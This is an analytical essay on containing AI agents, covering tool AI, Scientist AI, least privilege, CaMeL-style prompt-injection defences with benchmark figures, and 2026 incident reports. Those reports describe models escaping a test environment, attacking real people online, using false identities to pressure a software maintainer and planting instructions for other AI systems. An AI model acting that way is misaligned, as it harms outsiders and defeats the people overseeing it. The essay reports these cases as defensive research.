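When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool. It could not browse the web or do anything else outside the conversation. Plugins followed within months, and by 2025 OpenAI was selling Operator, which used websites on its customers' behalf. The tool downloads that Stein studied show the same shift from answering to acting, as does the Gmail connector, which gained the ability to send email. If Anyone Builds It explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's prediction that advanced AI would be a tool by default did not hold for long. Many people still use chatbots only to ask questions, but few companies now sell a leading model that can do nothing more than answer them.

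The evidence for the technical claim is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, without acting on anything. Gwern's essay would lead one to expect less from a tool. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The model was much better at mathematics than its predecessors, as one would expect from the claim about choosing how long to compute. It couldn't browse the web at first, so the improvement came from a kind of agency that required no actuators.

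That is encouraging for anyone who wants a capable AI with few tools, but training that improves answers may also produce a model that takes the initiative once somebody connects it to tools. In one of OpenAI's tests, where o1 had tools, it got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Gwern had noticed a related problem with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text but could imitate people pursuing goals. We can therefore infer little from a model's lack of tools about how it would behave with them.

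### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the main current attempt to build a capable AI that is not an agent. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals. As a second precaution, it has very few affordances.

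This design responds directly to the worry about persuasion. An oracle without tools can still choose its words. Scientist AI would instead take a statement and a context and return the probability that the statement is true. Given its data and assumptions there is only one correct number, which leaves no room to pick a more influential one. The number comes from averaging over many theories of how the world works:

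P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Theories get more weight if they fit the data and can be stated briefly. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. Averaging them gives a 10% chance of harm, whereas ordinary training might settle on the second theory and put the risk at zero.

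The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds rules for the data and the training. Developers must record most text in the data as "this person wrote X", and the predictor must estimate separately whether X is true. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, instead of imitating it. Developers must also never train or select a predictor based on the effects its answers have once people use them. They may record those effects as data for a later version, but may not reward the current one for them. Software around the predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by at least a set factor, compared with giving no answer.

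From these conditions the paper derives a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

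The proof is short, but it is hard to show that the two numbers are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either in practice. Testers could refute a low value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it. To show why *R* might be tiny, the paper describes a hypothetical predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users before it causes mass harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because a single wrong idea about what hurts people could cause all ten thousand. The paper calls the figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't rely on it, but this is still the kind of multiplication that Kroll and colleagues warned about.

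A more practical difficulty is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper describes asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again, which is the ordinary harness loop. The 2026 guarantee covers neither agents built this way nor deliberate misuse, and it leaves prompt injection to future work. The suggested remedy is to have the predictor check proposed actions, along with security measures and law.

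The checking role has become a large part of the proposal. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and other software permits the action only if the risks are below set limits. Partly independent controls back up the predictor. Here, Scientist AI is a safeguard added to an agent that has actuators. It may be a more trustworthy monitor than another agent because it has no stake in the outcome, but it still has to recognise the danger every time. The 2025 paper says it would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

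Gwern's technical claim matters most to whether a Scientist AI could be that capable. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can use probabilities to design good experiments without being an agent, and that more computing power should make its estimates more accurate. That seems possible in principle, but the 2026 paper only lists requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims, without a finished method, so there is not yet a full-scale Scientist AI to compare with the leading agents. Competition is another obstacle, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it favours more agentic AI systems. They see global coordination as the only way out of that race, and hope that a safer way to get many of the benefits would make agreement easier.

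### Stopping short of full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue for a less drastic limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They would let developers give models tools but not full autonomy, because they think risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They describe a scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, models choose which tools to call and when to continue, and at the highest, they write and run new code beyond limits that people have set. Mitchell and her colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people avoided disaster by checking other sources.

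The example supports human judgement, but the people in it had time, independent warning systems and good reason to doubt the report. Someone approving an agent's fortieth request of the afternoon has none of these, and may add no more than the humans did in late advanced chess. Some products already on sale also come close to the proposed line. A coding agent such as Codex routinely writes and runs its own programs, and its sandbox is the main thing keeping it off the top of the scale.

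## How are limits on tools and network access enforced?

Besides putting an agent in a sandbox like the one around Codex, builders can enforce a limit by leaving out a tool, weakening it, withholding the password it needs, cutting the network connection, inspecting each call, or instructing the model to respect the limit. Each measure depends on different software working correctly and on different assumptions about the surrounding system. The principles for choosing among them are much older than language models.

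### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. The best known is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of the paper's examples, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent already knows, while a boarding agent can also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might withhold printing from reservation agents so that a police request for a list goes to a manager senior enough to decide.

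Least privilege makes sense even for an agent nobody suspects, such as the reservation agent, because it mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after something goes wrong. The office assistant already has no tools for sending or deleting, but applying the principle strictly would also limit what it can read. When a user asks about Thursday's meeting, the assistant needs to see Thursday's calendar, not ten years of mail.

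Two other principles matter nearly as much for agents. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what is permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something that should be allowed, and a user complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and in normal use nobody notices. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery.

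Saltzer and Schroeder also asked how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same checks apply to an agent that can edit its own settings.

### From a missing tool to a written request

The table lists the main mechanisms, roughly from strongest to weakest.

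| Limit | What enforces it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool out | The harness, which has no code for the action | No other tool has the same effect, and the agent can't add tools |
| Read-only or draft-only version | The tool's own code | The code does what its description says |
| Fixed inputs and caps | The tool or the harness | The permitted values are harmless |
| Credentials that lack the right | The service that receives the request | No broader credentials are within reach |
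| No network, or a list of permitted destinations | The operating system or a relay that carries all traffic | Nobody can misuse a permitted destination |
| An isolated machine | The software that separates it from other machines | Nothing valuable is inside, and nothing inside controls anything outside |
| Tools granted for one task, then withdrawn | The harness | Somebody identified the task correctly |
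| A policy check on each call | Software between the model and the tool | The rules cover the case |
| An instruction in the prompt | Nothing outside the model | The model understands it and complies |

A read-only mail tool may use a login that can also send mail. An agent could then send mail through a bug in the tool, or by using a command line to find the login. A credential that the mail provider accepts only for reading prevents sending in both cases, because the provider's server refuses any request to send. A builder who can get such a credential should therefore use it for the read-only tool.

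Fixing some of a tool's inputs is useful when an agent needs an action tool but not everything the tool can do. The office assistant, for example, could have a tool that emails only its own user. The model would write the text and the harness would fill in the address, so a mistake by the model could confuse the user but not leak a contract to a stranger.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that a single web domain can offer very different actions. An agent that has seen confidential data might safely read a post on a social media site but not write one, and a list of permitted domains can only allow both or block both.

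Isolation has a similar gap. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that runs in a restricted container but can start the automated process that tests and releases a company's software. That process has access to live systems, so the agent can change them through it without leaving the container.

Granting tools for each task comes closest to the original definition of least privilege. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simple version in which the model names the tools a task requires and the harness disables the rest. If the model chooses after reading a stranger's email, the stranger may influence the choice. Even a short list of tools can allow too much, since an agent that can only search for files and move them can still put a confidential one on a public drive.

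A policy check can be more precise, because it examines each call and its inputs. It could allow mail to colleagues and block mail to anyone else, but somebody has to write the rules in advance.

Goel's small test, with ten runs per case, fits this order. Removing secrets from the agent's surroundings cut the unsafe runs from ten to none. Filtering suspicious text out of what the agent read cut them only from nine to five.

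### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a privilege it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers ran a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

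The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy notes that the code for the debugging output was originally correct. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated feature. The same can happen to an agent each time its builder adds a tool.

Suppose the office assistant gets a tool for sending mail to anyone, and a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward last month's contracts. The stranger can't open the user's mailbox, but if the assistant obeys, it uses the user's access on the stranger's behalf. The mail provider sees only a valid request from a valid account. Least privilege doesn't prevent this if the assistant's job includes both reading and sending mail.

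Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and each customer would hand over another for the output file. Typing the billing file's name would not give access to someone without a token for it. In the assistant's case, clicking "reply" could give the harness a token to send one message to one person, and the text of a stranger's email could not create another token.

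But Hardy's compiler was an ordinary program that would reliably use each token for its proper purpose. A language model that holds several tokens might be tricked into using the wrong one. Agent designers therefore also try to keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses the agent's actions.

### Deciding before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict agents to some degree, intended to prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once an agent has read it. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection while relying on current language models, so each design gives up some generality.

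The action-selector pattern is the simplest. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the order record, text hidden there can't mislead it. An office assistant built this way could open Thursday's calendar on the screen but couldn't provide the summary most people want from an assistant.

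Plan-then-execute lets the model see tool results but makes it commit to a list of actions first. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and another to send a message to John's address. It reads the calendar only after making this plan. A malicious calendar invitation could change the message's content, but it couldn't add a third call or change the recipient.

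Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since what a stranger writes should rarely determine which actions it takes. But some requests need a flexible plan. To tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the agent must first read old mail to find out who they are. The pattern also gives little protection when the attacker is the rightful recipient. If the user asks the agent to reply to the attacker's email, the attacker only has to influence what the reply contains.

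A builder can reduce a malicious file's influence on an agent by restricting what the reading step can output. For example, if the agent is searching a folder for invoices, a separate model can read each file and answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still cause that model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files.

### CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more general split between two models. A model without tools reads untrusted text, so that the model with tools never sees it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in a team's chat channel.

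1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and returns a value, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
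5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Hidden instructions in the channel can't add a tool call, because the program is already written, but they could make the second model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that blocks mail to any address from an untrusted source would stop this attack. It would also block mail to Bob's real address, which came from the same channel.

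Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL "finally bucks that trend". The test results largely support him on security. CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated jobs such as banking while injected text tries to divert them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that two injections succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a document that the attacker controlled, a case CaMeL's developers had never meant to cover. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's words, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

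CaMeL's policies make it much less useful. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models and no attacks, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with the policies off, and 37.5% with them on. Under attack, the attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. Separating planning from reading therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the policies stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The comparison may overstate how well the separation protects, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and an attacker who knew the design would probably do better.

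*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar tradeoff across the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and another system, Progent, each completed 59. Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, and the second required adapting CaMeL's code to the test, so CaMeL might do somewhat better if its own developers ran it.

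Two of the five failures that occurred without policies came from a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified. This recreated the ordinary agent loop inside the plan and made the separation useless.

### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's labels. The interpreter updates a value's label only when the program changes the value. If a secret causes the program to leave a public value unchanged, that value reveals something about the secret but is still labeled public. Their alternative is a small programming language whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs. An agent written in it completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models.

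Both failures again involved payment instructions in a document that the attacker had replaced. The agent could be misled because its planning model is allowed to declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. The attack fails when the model cannot do this, but the two models tested under that restriction completed about a sixth fewer tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, describes the general limit of such designs: when the plan is fixed, injected text cannot add calls to it, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

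Other successors to CaMeL check more of the program before it runs. Suppose a company requires its security team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect that a plan lacked this approval only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, detects the omission before any tool runs and gives the planning model the path that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a compiler checks which permissions the agent's code uses and rejects code that could send classified data over the network. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes for use in companies, including enforcement tiers based on risk. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, but has the same gap in its labels.

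Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a branch for each thing it expected might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

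A misleading web page could still make the model that reads it report something false, which would send the program down the wrong branch. Policies are little help here because a click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. It is much easier to write a policy for a tool called "send email", which is another reason to prefer narrow tools.

### Limits inside the tool

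CaMeL's policies depend on accurate information about what each tool does. Most harnesses rely on the tool's description, which may be out of date or wrong. Adam and colleagues at Brown University give the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also reports its use to an outside server. For a company with secret code, even that report could be a leak.

Their design gives each call to a tool only the authority that the user's request needs. An automatic analysis of the tool's code first lists the tool's possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the path is supplied only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such effect in a small sandbox, and the analysis confirms that no sandbox is missing. With every call, the user's software sends the limits for that call,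 such as allowing the tool to write only in the project folder. Much as in Hardy's remedy, the authority comes with the request, so the tool has no standing permission to misuse.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three programming sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. A single sandbox around the whole tool server, with one fixed policy, stopped one of the three harmful versions and blocked one of the harmless ones. The code analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one. The combination stopped all three harmful versions and allowed all three harmless ones.

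The experiment tested six cases that the designers chose, so it demonstrates the approach but doesn't measure how well it works in general. The designers also assumed that someone had already supplied the correct policy for each call. The prototype works only for tools written in the programming language Rust. In practice, a tool's developer would have to add the sandboxes, and the user would need proof that the server was running the same code that had been analyzed. Companies that write their own tools could meet these conditions more easily than people who install tools written by strangers.

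### Can a model learn the limits of its authority?

An instruction in the prompt works only through the model, and so does safety training. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe. A chatbot's harmful answer is harmful because of what it says, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold it. A request to delete user 7731 contains nothing harmful in itself. It is harmful if the user never authorised the deletion, or if the instruction came from an attacker. In their notation, an action *a* stays within bounds when

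auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

where auth(*a*) is the authority the action uses and *A* is the authority the user granted. Since *A* doesn't appear in the text the model reads, they argue, no amount of training on text can teach the model to respect it. Software outside the model has to hold the grant and check each action against it.

They support this by reinterpreting three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out a deletion like the one above in 78% of such attacks, whereas the untrained version refused. The attacks lacked the words the model had learned to associate with danger. Such training also made models fail at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% before. In another study, leading models without such training kept to least privilege from start to finish in under 15% of requests. When they failed to, it was often because the more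 powerful tool needed fewer inputs.

These results are good evidence against relying on training, but the argument's conclusion is too strong. The builder chooses whether the grant appears in the model's input. The input from Codex's harness, for example, lists the folders the model may write to. The model may still ignore this information or be tricked, which is reason enough to enforce the limit outside the model, but the problem is then unreliability rather than missing information. The deletion example also weakens the conclusion, because if the untrained model refused, its weights already contained some useful judgement about actions, and a bad training method removed it.

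Checks outside the model also depend on the user's grant of authority, which users rarely spell out. Somebody who asks an assistant to "sort out my inbox" hasn't said whether it may delete newsletters. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks first among the problems they leave unsolved, yet they also treat outside checks as an argument for removing defences from the model itself. The doctored payment document is a reason to keep those defences. The user authorised the agent to pay what the document said, so a check against the grant would let the payment through, and only a model or a person who found the document suspicious could stop it.

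## How much harm do limits prevent, and what do they cost?

Researchers can measure the value of a limit by giving an agent the same tasks with different sets of tools, attacking it, and counting how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly with prompt injection attacks. Incidents are harder to interpret because nobody ran the same agent without the tool for comparison, but they include harm that no attacker caused.

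### Choosing tools before reading

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that CaMeL's developers later used to test their system. It included a tool filter, a simple defence of the kind Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention. Before reading anything a stranger could have written, the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose the tools it needed for the task, and the filter disabled the rest. An agent that had to summarise some emails, for example, kept the tool for reading mail and lost the one for sending it.

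The attack succeeded in about half of the benchmark's 629 test cases without a defence, and in 7.5% with the filter. (For the rate without a defence, the paper gives both 48% and 58% for what appears to be the same attack.) Under attack, the agent also completed more of the users' tasks with the filter (56%) than without it (50%).

The filter worked because many of the benchmark's users want to look something up, while the attackers want something sent or changed. But in 17% of cases, or about 107, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The attack succeeded in about 47 cases overall. If all of those were among the 107, it worked in 44% of them, which isn't far below the rate with no defence. The filter seems to have stopped nearly all the attacks that needed other tools, and left the rest about as likely to succeed as before. It would protect an office much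 less if staff mostly asked their agents to send things.

The filter also works only if the model can predict which tools a task will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and they wrote 60 new tasks that all do. For example, an agent buying something online might reach a checkout page that requires a code sent by email, and then need a mail tool that looked irrelevant when the user made the request.

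On these tasks, the same filter cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 38% to 4%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 53% to 8%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 2% of the tasks, down from 52% and 60% respectively. CaMeL completed none.

Part of this collapse comes from the test's rules. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. A real assistant without a mail tool could ask its user to read out the code, which would take a few seconds. The 8% is therefore a better estimate of the filter's effect on an agent running unattended than on one whose user is at the keyboard.

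Limits that can change during the task did better. A system called DRIFT starts from a plan and checks each departure from it. With GPT-4o, it let through fewer than 1% of the attacks and completed 30% of the tasks, which is still a loss of nearly half the tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that training the model to resist injections may be the more practical defence. A version of Llama 3.3 trained this way completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded. But only 12% of attacks succeeded on the ordinary version, which completed just 10% of the tasks and so may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. The attacks were also fixed text that the defences' developers could have seen. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks which adapt to the defence got past four of five defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The exception,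 Progent, works by restricting access to tools, and it reduced GPT-4o's completion rate on the AgentDyn tasks to 7%.

### Showing a tool only when it is authorised

Instead of choosing tools once at the start, a harness can choose them again at every step. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a harness that does this for a library of 100 tools covering mail, calendars and files. A description of each tool lists what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Before each step, the harness looks for the cheapest route from the current situation to the user's goal, where

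cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk

A tool has a risk of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it does something irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending mail or money. The builder sets λ according to how much inconvenience they will accept for safety. At λ = 2, one irreversible step counts as much as nine read-only ones.

The harness then shows the model only the next tool on that route, and hides even that tool if it is risky and unauthorised. If a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the agent searches for the email, reads it and writes a draft. The sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool never appears. When no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the harness stops and asks for help.

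Iyer and Babu compared this method with four simpler ones. They wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorised its use, added 102 ordinary tasks, and attacked each of the 80 with three differently worded injections. In the main test, the agent was a simple program that followed every injected instruction naming a tool visible to it.

| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
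|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Those it could run at that moment | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| The next one on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| The next one on the cheapest route, if authorised | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Cutting the visible risky tools from 26 to fewer than three did nothing to stop these attacks, because the remaining tools included the one the attacker wanted. So a shorter list isn't necessarily safer, even if it contains no command line.

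The tasks were unusually favourable to the method, so the lack of any apparent drawback in the last column may not hold elsewhere. Every tool came with an accurate description, and a complete route to the goal existed from the start. AgentDyn's tasks lack such a route, and a similar approach made the agent lose most of its usefulness on them. The results also depend on λ. At 0.5, the harness selected dangerous shortcuts and then withheld the tools they needed, so the agent failed half of the tasks that required an authorised action.

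Iyer and Babu also ran the last two methods with seven real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For each model, 25% of the attacks succeeded with the shortest-route method and none with the full one. The full method used about 17% more text per task because of the extra confirmation steps. The results were probably identical across models because, where the service allowed it, the test forced the model to pick a tool at every step, often from a list of one. The 25% is the share of the 80 tasks in which the shortest route exposed the dangerous tool, so it is a poor measure of how easily the models are fooled.

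The protection depends on where the authorisation comes from. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text record that the user had approved the action, the attacks' success rate went back up to 25%. Their own rules are also loose in places. For example, they treat reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, which few users would regard as consent. They acknowledge that they wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and say the most important gap is that they did not test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

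### Fewer tools or less power

These experiments mostly concern tools that let a model act. Withholding tools that help it find or work out an answer makes it less accurate, and developers sometimes publish scores that show the difference. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The model answered 37.5% correctly without tools and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 95% without tools and 100% with code.

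Newer models may lose more or less than this, and a search tool can raise an exam score by finding the answer instead of helping the model reason. Still, the model kept most of its score without any tools. The benchmarks don't require it to send, buy or delete anything, so a builder could withhold every actuator without lowering either score. Office work is different because even a very capable model can't summarise a mailbox it can't access.

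Some builders report that removing tools improved their agents. The best-known example is d0, an agent at the web hosting company Vercel that answered employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. According to Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025), the original agent had specialised tools for tasks such as finding tables, checking syntax and planning queries. The published code lists 17 tools. The new version has two, one that runs any command in a sandbox and one that runs database queries.

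Vercel compared the versions on five questions with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The old agent answered four correctly and took 275 seconds on average, while the new one answered all five and took 77 seconds. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence because it comes from one question, but the difference in speed is more convincing, particularly because the old agent took 100 steps on the question it failed and the new one answered it in 19. Vercel sells the sandbox it used, which gives it a reason to favor the result.

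Withholding tools as a safety strategy means reducing what an agent can do. Vercel increased what its agent could do, because a command line can do the work of all the lookup tools and much more. The limits around the agent kept it safe. The sandbox contained a copy of the files that describe the company's data. According to Vercel's description of a talk about d0, the agent queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema. If the model wrote a query that deleted a table, the warehouse should reject it.

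*Testing if "bash is all you need"*, an account of later tests by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, concludes that direct database queries are faster and use less text than the command line when the data has a clear structure. The command line was more useful for exploring files and checking answers. A builder who wants a narrow agent for structured data can therefore leave out the command line, and may save money by doing so.

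### Network access left on

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw how several AI models used an internet connection that they needed only for downloading software. The institute was testing how well the models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

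AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to mislead other people, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and left messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

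AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent had broken out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's own systems, and none had tried to. The sandbox was meant to protect only AISI, which it did, but the harm was directed at others.

AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in some runs an error in the instructions made them think they couldn't reach it by the intended route. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed. AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so nobody told them. Its general security monitoring could raise an alarm only afterwards. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly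 enough as models improved.

A narrower connection might have prevented the harm without spoiling the test. The agents needed to download tools, but AISI could have kept a local copy of the usual software and disconnected everything else. A list of permitted websites would have been weaker, because it might well have included GitHub, where many developers publish their tools and where the agent submitted its malicious code. A more useful rule would let agents read from a site but not post to it, a distinction Adam and colleagues made about social media. However, a fully disconnected test could underestimate what a criminal with the same model and a normal internet connection could do.

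AISI still allows some internet access, but now treats it as something that staff must justify for each evaluation, "rather than a default". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. One consequence of having left the connection open was that AISI went about two months without some of its most important tests.

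### Does the model know the people are real?

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether the agents had misunderstood the situation and would have behaved well if they had known that the people were real. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

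This is a good argument for putting the limit in the network. A better briefing might reduce such behaviour, but a model's understanding can't serve as the barrier if the model can give the right answer about a situation and then act against that answer. AISI (2026) concludes the same in its account of the investigation, and adds that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

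Anthropic had a related problem with a limit that existed only in the instructions. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. This false statement may have been worse than saying nothing about internet access, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the simulation. Someone could have caught the error by trying to open an outside web page from the test environment before the tests started.

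Finding the failures afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but missed the set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the four. Anthropic looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training and could not identify a single cause, but it reports that this kind of biased reasoning has become less common across its released models.

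AISI compared its incident with a security disclosure OpenAI made on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October OpenAI went further than AISI had. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models will no longer be able to reach the internet during training. This removes access while a model's behaviour is still changing and nobody can yet predict it. Training will presumably be less realistic, since OpenAI will have to teach its models to use the web without giving them access to it.

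### More capable models

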